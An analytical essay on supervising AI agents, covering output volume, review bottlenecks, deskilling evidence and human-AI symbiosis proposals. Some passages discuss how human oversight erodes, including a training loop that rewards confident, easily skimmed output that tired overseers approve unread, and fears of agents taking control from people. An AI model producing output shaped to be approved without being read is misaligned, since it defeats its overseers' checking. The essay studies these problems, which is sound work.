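| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At that reading speed, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words. A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer who never slept would read less than half of it. Nobody needs to read it all, just as a manager doesn't read every email her staff send, but engineers evidently have to rely on tests, samples and summaries, and they won't see anything those miss.

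### More work on running the agents

Employees responded by doing more *meta-work*, the researchers' term for running the agents instead of working on the task itself. It includes writing instructions for groups of agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and having one agent review another. Some employees built an agent to sort their other agents' requests by importance, and some gave their agents performance reviews. Dominguez reports that the number of written standing instructions for agents rose from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year.

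The researchers measured meta-work by running an automatic classifier on a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and Hochstein gives 29% for the infrastructure group, the highest of any group. Bot Mutiny describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the classifier counted sessions, which can last a minute or a day. The figure also excludes anything people do away from Claude, such as thinking about what to ask for.

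An agent that sorts other agents' requests takes over part of the coordinator's job. This directly addresses the juice-box problem, and it may be the only way for one person to handle hundreds of sessions. But she also has to decide whether to believe what the sorting agent reports. If it wrongly files a serious problem under "routine", she may never hear about it.

The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Part of the increase reflects the company's growth, but meetings rose by 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now spend more time on strategy, which people need to discuss. That would fit the normative reading of the argument for human coordination, in which people keep the decisions about purpose,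 but more people and faster projects could also produce more meetings.

Hiring changed in the same direction. In their interview notes, managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on expertise in a particular field. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, although the company hired more technical staff overall. Hochstein points out that if an industry stops hiring junior staff, it will eventually run out of senior staff.

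### Whether the agents caused the increase in output

Engineers' commits (saved changes to code) rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. This doesn't show that agents caused the rise, because the company also tripled in size within a year and its revenue grew sharply. Dominguez trusts this figure the least of any in the study.

The researchers therefore compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. They dated adoption to an engineer's first month with at least five agent sessions. Their method, *two-way fixed effects*, controls for lasting differences between engineers, such as one always writing more code than another, and for anything that affects everyone in the same month, such as a product launch. Output rose markedly after adoption.

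The main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. Someone may start using agents in the same month she begins a project that needs a lot of code. Her output would have jumped anyway, but the method would count the increase as an effect of the agents.

To check quality, the researchers compared each person's agent-written code with code that person wrote by hand in the same month and directory. They looked at how much of it people deleted within 90 days, how much they reverted, and signs of hasty work such as notes to fix something later. People deleted and reverted the two kinds of code at similar rates. The comparison is careful, but people remove only the faults that somebody notices or that break something. Where nobody has time to read most of the output, a low removal rate is weaker evidence of quality than in a team that reads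 everything.

Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Anthropic sells the agents and was preparing to list on the stock market, so it had a reason to present them as fast workers held back by people. It published totals and charts without the underlying data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The study openly reports idle agents and vanishing junior jobs, which counts somewhat in its favour. Even so, Anthropic's staff get new models first and understand them unusually well, so its figures are a poor guide to how an insurance company or a bus operator would manage.

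### Evidence from other companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. As at Anthropic, interviewees described reduced hiring but few layoffs. They said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, so the new work of coordination seems to extend beyond Anthropic. But all 58 companies are Anthropic's customers, and interviews can't measure how many hours agents spend waiting or how much of their output anyone reads.

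Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, highlights a finding that workers can feel watched when leaders push AI. The study of Anthropic's staff similarly describes private work as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Agents can use a decision only if somebody has written it down where they can find it, so a company that arranges its work to suit agents has a reason to record much more of what its people do.

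The best evidence that checking limits output comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). The researchers used records from 718 firms on the same software analytics platform to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents increased the lines of code people added by 30% and *pull requests* (proposed code changes submitted for review) by 23%. Completed work, measured by tasks resolved, showed no statistically significant increase, and the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 12%.

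Review bottlenecks account for much of the missing gain. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. This evidence is stronger than Anthropic's because it covers hundreds of firms and the researchers don't sell agents, though the data end in March 2026, so they don't cover the latest models. It also suggests that the load on reviewers grows faster than the number of changes. If 23% more pull requests arrive and each takes, say, 20% longer to review, total review time rises by about 48%.

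Suppose a company went further and ordered its developers to double their output with AI. If they review one another's work, twice as many pull requests would mean that each developer spends either twice as long on reviews or half as long on each one. The share of changes later reverted might not rise even if quality fell because, as with Anthropic's code, it wouldn't reflect faults that hurried reviewers had let through and nobody had yet found.

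### Errors in a long chain

Even a very reliable agent needs checking when the work has many steps. Suppose the bus report takes 50 steps, from finding the first tender to formatting the last page, and each step has a 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, so nearly two reports in three would contain at least one error.

A checker that catches and repairs 80% of the errors lowers the chance of an uncorrected error at each step from 2% to 0.4%, and raises the chance of a flawless report to 0.996⁵⁰, or 82%. This large gain from an imperfect checker explains why companies put so much effort into review. The calculation assumes that checking does no harm. A checker that also raised a false alarm on 5% of the correct steps would interrupt the analyst needlessly about two and a half times per report.

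The calculation also assumes that the steps are *independent*, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. This is often false. If the search agent misreads the brief and looks for minibuses, every later step will be wrong too. For the same average error rate, such clustering makes flawless reports more common, because the errors are concentrated in fewer reports. In the extreme case, 2% of reports are wrong at every step and the other 98% are flawless. But the bad reports are wrong from beginning to end, and a consistency check won't expose them because their parts agree with one another.

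Independence matters even more for the checkers. Suppose the analyst adds a second checker that also catches 80% of errors. If the two miss different errors at random, only 4% of errors get past both, and the chance of a flawless report rises to 96%. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 82%. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case because they learned from the same data. For example, both may accept an invented battery price because it looks like other battery prices.

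A person probably misses different errors than the model does, so she is valuable as a second checker even if she catches fewer. If she caught only half of the errors that got past the first checker, the chance of a flawless report would still rise from 82% to 90%. To do that, she must be alert enough to check properly and know enough about buses to doubt a plausible price.

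## Whether supervision erodes the skills it requires

The analyst can doubt a plausible battery price because she spent years filling in such tables herself. Now an agent fills them in, and she gets less of the practice that taught her what to doubt. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

### Bainbridge's argument

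Her argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the work they know how to specify. The operator gets whatever is left, along with the job of watching the machine.
2. Skills and knowledge fade when people don't use them.
3. Someone who isn't controlling a process has only a rough idea of its current state.
4. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest.

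Operators who mostly supervise get little practice, yet they must take over in the hardest cases. Bainbridge explains that an experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few small actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. After a long spell of watching an automatic system, the expert may handle the controls like a beginner, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own handling.

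It also takes time to learn what a process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone answering an alarm can't do.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

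The argument applies only partly to the analyst. A reactor can fail within seconds, but a bus report can usually wait while she opens the tender, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't short of time. The concern about losing practice applies to her more closely. Haldar, who blogs about AI agents, asks whether a person who has only clicked a button for a hundred tasks could still step in and fix the next one.

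### Supervising agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer", and they rely on three terms from research on automation:

- *Automation bias* is accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The analyst sees a bus price in the agent's table and doesn't open the tender, which gives a higher one.
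- *Situation awareness* is perceiving and understanding the relevant facts as they stand now. The analyst lacks it if she doesn't know that the search agent switched to an older price list an hour ago.
- *Approval fatigue* sets in when a person has to approve so many requests that she stops paying close attention to them. She clicks "yes" to the fortieth request to open a file, and then to the forty-first, which is a request to delete one.

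Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through training. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings, and often judge agents by how many users approve of their work. Suppose the analyst rejects six in ten seriously flawed drafts when she is alert, but only two in ten when she is tired. If training treats her approvals as successes, her tiredness makes it discourage the flaws less and reward whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make it easier to approve the next draft without reading it.

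This loop could arise without any developer intending it, but Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and don't measure it. It should be weakest in work such as coding, where a program can test the result and training depends less on anyone's approval.

One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and require attention that a tired overseer doesn't have.

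The third view is that better-aligned AI will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that training it on the approvals of worn-out overseers would make matters worse. This is a good reply to people who expect training on human ratings to solve the problem by itself, but it is less convincing in general, because an agent that rarely makes mistakes needs less checking however tired its overseer is.

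Their position paper contains no new experiments, and much of the research it cites is about people who use AI to help with a task. Applying those findings to people who supervise agents for months is an inference.

### Less effort, worse performance and lost skill

Studies of AI and skill often measure one of several effects, and readers mistake it for another. For example, a driver who follows a satnav pays less attention to street signs. If the satnav breaks, he may take several wrong turns that day, but his loss of skill is lasting only if he still gets lost after weeks of driving without it. A driver who has always used a satnav may have no skill to lose because he never learned the streets.

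In a well-known 2025 Microsoft survey by Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) caution in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that such surveys are observational and may not capture AI's causal effects. People may, for example, give AI the tasks that needed little thought anyway. Saving effort is also one of the main reasons to use a tool, so the finding alone isn't evidence of harm.

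An MIT study by Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people writing essays and found reduced connectivity between brain regions in those who used a language model. Mitchell and colleagues cite it as initial evidence of a cognitive cost. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) lists it among studies with small samples. The reduced connectivity also doesn't mean that the people who used a model became worse writers, since someone who composes fewer sentences will probably show less of the brain activity that composing requires.

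Liu and colleagues measured performance directly, in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some had help from OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. Weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers, so more of them may have remained in the AI group.

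A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The fraction experiments are therefore weaker evidence that AI makes people give up than that it lowers their scores.

The losses were concentrated among people who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the more capable or motivated ones may have preferred hints. The people without AI had also solved 11 problems by themselves, so some of the gap reflects practice that the AI users missed. The final problems came straight after the others, so the experiments show worse performance within a quarter of an hour but can't show whether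 the loss lasts.

### Doctors who had used AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compares 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

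Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
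|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. That fits Budzyń and colleagues' explanation of the Polish result, that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor who expects to have the AI back the next day may look less carefully and perform worse without it, but he might recover if it were gone for good.

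The Polish result may also have little to do with AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Busier doctors might have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. Detection with AI was also below the earlier rate without it, which would be surprising if AI helps and only unaided skill had declined, though after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and lists changes in the mix of patients and the season among the other possible explanations.

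The Norwegian trial doesn't prove safety either. For experienced doctors, its margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. That phase also came an average of 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Together, the two studies make a temporary drop plausible but don't establish a lasting one.

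### Learning to program with AI

Shen and Tamkin studied whether people acquire a skill in the first place when they use AI. They gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar code library, and let half of them use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15%, though the paper reports 17%) and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

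The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor of coding agents needs most. The programmers without AI encountered a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and had to work out what caused them. Four people who handed all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, but the pattern matches the one Liu and colleagues found with fractions.

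More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, but the session lasted about an hour and nobody's job depended on learning Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than their chat assistant because agents require less participation, but they didn't test this.

Evidence over longer periods is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who appeared on the rosters of elite contests. The study is observational, so some people may have turned to AI because they had stopped improving.

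*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 students and found no significant effect of AI use on exam results. The estimate was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. In three of the studies, students in the AI group could also use AI in the exam, so their results measured how well they worked with help. Results differed significantly depending on whether the exam allowed AI. The average therefore doesn't refute Shen and Tamkin, but it counts against a general claim that people learn less whenever they use AI.

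### Where experienced supervisors come from

Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. The analyst is in the same position as those operators, because she learned about battery prices as a junior by extracting them from tenders, which an agent now does in minutes. The client used to pay for a junior's table, but it is now a training expense, and the company that pays for it may lose the trained analyst to a competitor that doesn't train its own.

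Anthropic has already cut the junior share of its technical hiring, and a shortage caused by such cuts would take years to appear. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior analysts, 40 of whom leave each year, and it takes eight years to train a replacement. If companies halve their intake from 40 juniors a year to 20, the number of seniors doesn't change for eight years. If they notice the decline in year ten and restore the old intake, the smaller groups of juniors keep reaching senior level until year 17, and the industry ends up with 800 seniors.

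That may be enough if each senior can supervise more work by then, or if AI needs less supervision. AI is improving fast enough that a company could reasonably bet on either. But even if that bet succeeds, a board that wants human control on principle will still need someone who can tell when to stop the work.

The Norwegian trial offers some reassurance, since inexperienced doctors showed no loss of skill after using AI. But those doctors still held the instrument and did every examination themselves while the AI pointed things out, whereas a junior who supervises an extraction agent may never extract a price.

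One alternative is to teach supervision directly by giving juniors old reports with known errors to find. Bainbridge thought quite primitive simulators could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended training people in general strategies for solving problems. She also saw an irony in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to her paper, similarly argues that designers treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. A junior trained only on a checklist would probably miss a new kind of error in a tender.

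### Remedies and tests of them

Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies, including having the overseer record her own judgment before she sees the AI's. If the analyst first writes down that the buses should cost 40 to 50 million dollars, a total of 31 million will stand out, but she may find reasons to believe that total if she sees it first. Making the estimate also gives her some practice.

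Other remedies add deliberate friction. Before a risky step, the system might prompt the supervisor to say which assumption her approval depends on. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports research by Renee Gosline in which well-placed friction improved results with little loss of efficiency. But users may dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI, so a company that designs for customer satisfaction has a reason to remove the friction.

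Breaks and shared shifts reduce fatigue but don't maintain skill. To maintain it, Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task and having them practice regularly without AI. Bainbridge likewise suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

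Companies can also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Planting errors is compatible with this warning if the errors are rare and the company reveals each one soon afterwards, so that the analyst learns about her own checking and doesn't blame the agent. Tracking how long she spends on each approval is riskier. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and an analyst who knows about it can leave a file open without reading it.

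Most tests of remedies involve learners. Liu and colleagues describe a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, while a version designed as a tutor partly reduced the harm. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 people learning to program to one of three AI systems. The group that gained the most had a practice workbench and an AI that was not allowed to supply complete solutions. Of the other two groups, one had an ordinary chatbot and the other had an AI teacher with the same restriction but no workbench. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the result is very uncertain. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomised trial in an introductory computing course, found that brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning, which may help them learn but doesn't show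 that they know more.

A test closer to supervisors' work would randomly assign some analysts to do every tenth report by hand. After a year, researchers would compare how many planted errors each group caught. They would then test everyone again after a month without AI to see whether any decline was temporary or lasting.

The practice would add many hours of work. If a report takes 40 hours by hand and 4 hours to supervise, ten supervised reports take 40 hours, but doing one of the ten by hand raises the total to 76. If better agents cut supervision to one hour per report, the totals become 10 and 49 hours. Bainbridge wrote that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators, which she called perhaps the final irony. Each improvement in the agents makes that investment look harder for the analyst's employer to justify.

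## Proposals for human-AI symbiosis

The analyst loses practice because her agents do the work while she waits for the results. If she went through the tenders with an AI, questioning each price as it came up, she would keep using her knowledge of buses. Proposals for human-AI symbiosis describe this kind of partnership, in which the machine takes part in the person's thinking from start to finish. They differ in how close the partnership should be, and the boldest would connect the person to the machine through a device in the brain.

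### Symbiosis, tools and delegation

Symbiosis requires a lasting partnership in which both sides contribute and the work goes back and forth. For example, the analyst suggests that batteries will get cheaper, the AI shows how that would change yearly costs, and the new figures make her question how long the buses will last. Tools, automation and delegation lack this exchange. A spreadsheet only calculates what she tells it to, and automation does the task in her place. When she *delegates*, as she does with her six agents, she hands over a goal and gets a result back later.

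*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five roles for the user of an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Symbiosis is closest to the collaborator's role, but it also requires a partnership that lasts beyond one conversation. A user who only approves or observes has delegated the work, even if the agent communicates with them often.

Biologists use "symbiosis" for close associations between species, whether or not both benefit. In *mutualism* both partners benefit, in *commensalism* one benefits and the other is unaffected, and in *parasitism* one benefits at the other's expense. The association is optional for a partner that can live alone and obligatory for one that can't.

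It is unclear whether an AI system can benefit from anything, so the party that benefits besides the user is usually the company selling it. If the analyst's reports improve and the seller profits, both benefit. If her reports don't improve, her skill fades and she keeps paying, the arrangement is closer to parasitism. Dependence is easier to judge than benefit. Her use of the AI is optional at first, but it may become obligatory after several years in which she hasn't built a cost table herself. The seller has other customers and never depends on her in the same way, so it can raise the price.

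### Licklider's partnership

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took his model from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree's ovary, so neither species can survive without the other. He hoped for a partnership between humans and computers that would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

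Licklider contrasted symbiosis with two existing arrangements. In one, machines merely extended a person's arm or eye. In the other, engineers had tried and failed to automate a system completely, and people did what the machines couldn't. Licklider didn't count the second as symbiosis because the people were there "more to help than to be helped". The operators in Bainbridge's plants were in the same position.

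Licklider's evidence that scientists needed a computer as a partner was a log of his own working time in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise the same way. It took him several hours to convert the figures to a common measure, and then he saw what he needed within seconds. He also found, to his embarrassment, that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable.

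If a machine had done all the preparation instantly, he would have finished in 15% of the time, or 6.7 times as fast. If it had made the preparation ten times faster, the job would have gone 4.3 times as fast. But the log covers one man, who admitted that the sampling was inadequate and that keeping records became his main activity. These estimates are also valid only if preparation is separate from thought. Someone who converts six sets of figures by hand learns how the experiments differ, which they might miss if given a finished graph.

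Licklider expected people to set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and judge results. They would also handle situations so unlikely that nobody had programmed for them. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, draw graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. He saw language as perhaps the most serious obstacle, because people could give each other a goal but had to specify each step for a computer.

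Today's agents accept goals in plain English, which largely removes that obstacle and also makes delegation easy. A person who can state a goal and leave the agent to work doesn't need a close partnership. Licklider thought symbiosis unnecessary for problems that people can think through in advance. He wanted it for problems they can formulate only by working on them. The bus company, for example, may ask whether it can afford to replace its whole fleet, then realise from the first figures that the useful question is which routes to convert first.

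Licklider also suspected that the partnership would be temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do significant military thinking by 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". His argument is therefore about comparative skill and does not support the view that people are entitled to stay in charge. Models can now form hypotheses as well as test them, but they are still poor at judging which findings matter, so the period of partnership he foresaw has probably not ended.

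Much of what Licklider needed didn't exist in 1960, including computers that many people could share. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) describes how he worked towards it as the first director of a Pentagon research office founded in 1962. He emphasised funding for shared computers, and his idea of a network of "thinking centers" helped prepare the way for the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet.

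### Engelbart's system

Engelbart asked what already makes people more capable than their bare brains. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, lists four aids: physical tools, language, methods and training. He treated the person and these aids as one system, and thought that engineers should redesign it as a whole. Computers would amplify the intelligence of this system without raising anyone's native ability. (Whether the system is also a single mind is a further question, which philosophers discuss under the name "extended mind".)

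A change in one part of the system can alter the others. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copied any typed line the writer swept it across. Besides saving retyping, it would let people write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, so they could handle more complicated ideas. Word processors now do this. An analyst who can recalculate a table in seconds may try 20 interest rates instead of having to justify one. To benefit, she needs a method for comparing the results and some training in it, which a company doesn't get just by buying the software.

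To show how much a tool matters, Engelbart fastened a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slower and less precise, hurrying made the letters bigger, and copying the passage twice tired his arm. He suggested that if people had never had a handier writing tool, they would have kept different records, written fewer long arguments and built a different society. The experiment is good evidence that a bad tool slows writing, but the effect on society is a conjecture. It also doesn't follow that every improvement to a tool improves thought, because easier writing does little for someone who has no ideas to write down.

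Engelbart's framework includes an "executive capability". Writing a memo takes planning, composing, copying and distributing, and the executive capability calls on each of these at the right time. Engelbart treated this planning, selecting and supervising as part of the system, and said it relies on habit, strategy and rules of thumb. In his example of an architect working with a computer "clerk", the architect does most of this executive work. The architect draws an excavation, studies it from above and changes the walls, while the clerk calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The two exchange information at every step of the design, so the example fits the definition of symbiosis better than most work with today's agents does.

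The dependence in Engelbart's system is often obligatory, since nobody could run a modern bus company without writing. This dependence seems harmless, partly because no supplier can take writing away. An analyst who has built her methods around a rented AI model is less secure, because the model's owner can change or withdraw it.

### Cyborgism

*Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) proposed that humans and AI work closely together on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI planned to have automated assistants do much of this research under human oversight. Kees and janus feared that making AI good enough to do this would hasten the arrival of agents powerful enough to take control from people.

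Kees and janus wanted to use *base models*, which are language models that companies have not yet trained to act as assistants. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it can continue a lecture or a quarrel from its opening without pursuing a goal. It would do an employee's job badly because it drifts off the subject and has no access to the current date. But Kees and janus saw advantages in the same traits, because a base model can take up any line of thought, approach a problem afresh each time, and produce a few excellent ideas among many poor ones.

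Their main example is Loom, a program that displays text as a branching tree. The user asks for several continuations from any point, discards the bad ones and continues from a good one. Suppose the analyst drafts the bus report this way, choosing among four continuations at each of five steps. She reads 20 continuations and selects one of 1,024 possible drafts. The model generates varied continuations and she chooses the ones that suit her purpose, so Kees and janus describe the user as "the only one steering".

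That description is slightly too strong, even for a base model. If none of the continuations mentions leasing the buses, she may never consider it, although she can write that branch herself. Kees and janus also acknowledged that much of their evidence was anecdotal.

Leading models now work as agents, and the old list of weaknesses no longer describes them. A model that completes a 27-hour programming task can stay coherent for more than a few pages. Cyborgism's strategic purpose was to get useful work from AI without helping to create agents, and it has largely lapsed because companies built agents anyway. Kees and janus had foreseen the pressure to build them. They observed that a missile becomes more accurate if it steers itself, and warned that people would always be tempted to collect data on how humans steer AI and use it to automate the steering.

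The analyst can still use the branching method with an agent, by asking for five outlines, choosing one, and asking for five versions of its first page. But she can no longer assume that she alone steers the work, because training has given the agent tendencies that affect the outlines it offers and any advice it gives about choosing among them. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for her to choose without asking the agent's opinion.

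The balance of dependence has also changed. A base model needed a person to direct its text, but the person could write without the model. Agents need much less direction, and people who work with them every day may find it harder to work without them.

### Agents designed for collaboration

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accept that AI systems will act as agents, and want engineers to design them to work with people. They object to the belief that AI naturally develops towards automation, but not to all automation. They propose technical problems for researchers who want AI to develop differently.

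One proposal is to build "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work. Developers usually judge an agent by its final output, which does little to make its work easy for people to follow. In the bus report, a white box agent would show that it had found no price for a replacement battery and had entered an estimate. The analyst could correct the estimate before the agent used it in the calculation.

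Such agents are hard to train because most professions don't record how they work. A finished painting doesn't include the painter's earlier attempts. Programming is an exception, since public code repositories preserve revisions. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine that open-source software had never existed and that coding agents produced only finished programs in machine code, which people can't read. They think those coding agents would have replaced programmers instead of amplifying their abilities, and that most other professions are heading for a similar situation.

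They acknowledge that their remedy has an awkward side effect. Companies are already rushing to record how people work, often so they can automate the work. A record of the analyst's corrections could train an agent that works with her or one that replaces her, and her employer chooses which. Kees and janus worried about this temptation.

White box agents would also give her more to read if they gave a full account of every step. Anthropic's engineers already get far more output from their agents than they could read. A useful design would probably show an assumption only when it is doubtful or affects the answer, and keep the rest available on request. It would also link to the actual tender, because an agent's description of its own work can be wrong.

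Unger and Narayanan also want agents fast enough for conversation. They compare current agents to a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question, which is delegation at best. Licklider made the same complaint about a commander who formulates a problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow and gets an answer next week, long after the battle has ended. If the analyst asks 30 questions, 20-minute answers mean ten hours of waiting, while five-second answers mean two and a half minutes. Exploring a problem requires many questions that may lead nowhere, and the shorter wait makes it practical to ask them.

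Fast answers may be worse, however, because models often solve hard problems better when they reason for longer. An agent could give a quick provisional answer and keep working, but then the user has to notice if a later, better answer contradicts it. Unger and Narayanan call their directions tentative and experimental, so the case for them depends largely on whether people and AI do better together. Other researchers have measured this.

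### Links to the brain

A *brain-computer interface* records brain activity and turns it into commands, or sends information to the brain by stimulating it. In *The Merge*, Vance describes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016. Arbaugh is paralysed from the neck down and used to operate a computer by tapping its screen with a stick in his mouth. In January 2024 a surgeon opened his skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. He can now move a cursor by thinking about where to move it. Vance writes of AI fused into Arbaugh's brain, but the implant is more like a computer mouse than a shared mind. Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials.

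Implants can also restore speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes Casey Harrell, whose speech was damaged by ALS, a disease of the nerves that control muscles. He has used his implant at home for two years without researchers present, and he works full time. Such patients benefit enormously but depend heavily on the supplier. People who received implants to restore sight now have abandoned hardware in their eyes because the major companies behind the devices went out of business.

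Interfaces for healthy people are much less advanced. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, announced about $250 million of funding in January 2026. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue. Subsense is working on particles that people would inhale through the nose (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Both are still research programmes, and existing devices that avoid surgery can be very slow. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that one such device achieved less than 0.5 bits per second at pointing and clicking, compared with about 5 to 6 for a mouse.

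Musk and Altman want these links for more than medicine. Musk argues that people need to become symbiotic with AI to survive in the long term, and that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. In a 2017 blog post also called *The Merge*, Altman argues that people and AI will fight if both want to be the dominant species, so he thinks it would be better for them to become one team. He wrote that the merge had already begun with phones and social media, and could take the form of electrodes or just a close friendship with a chatbot.

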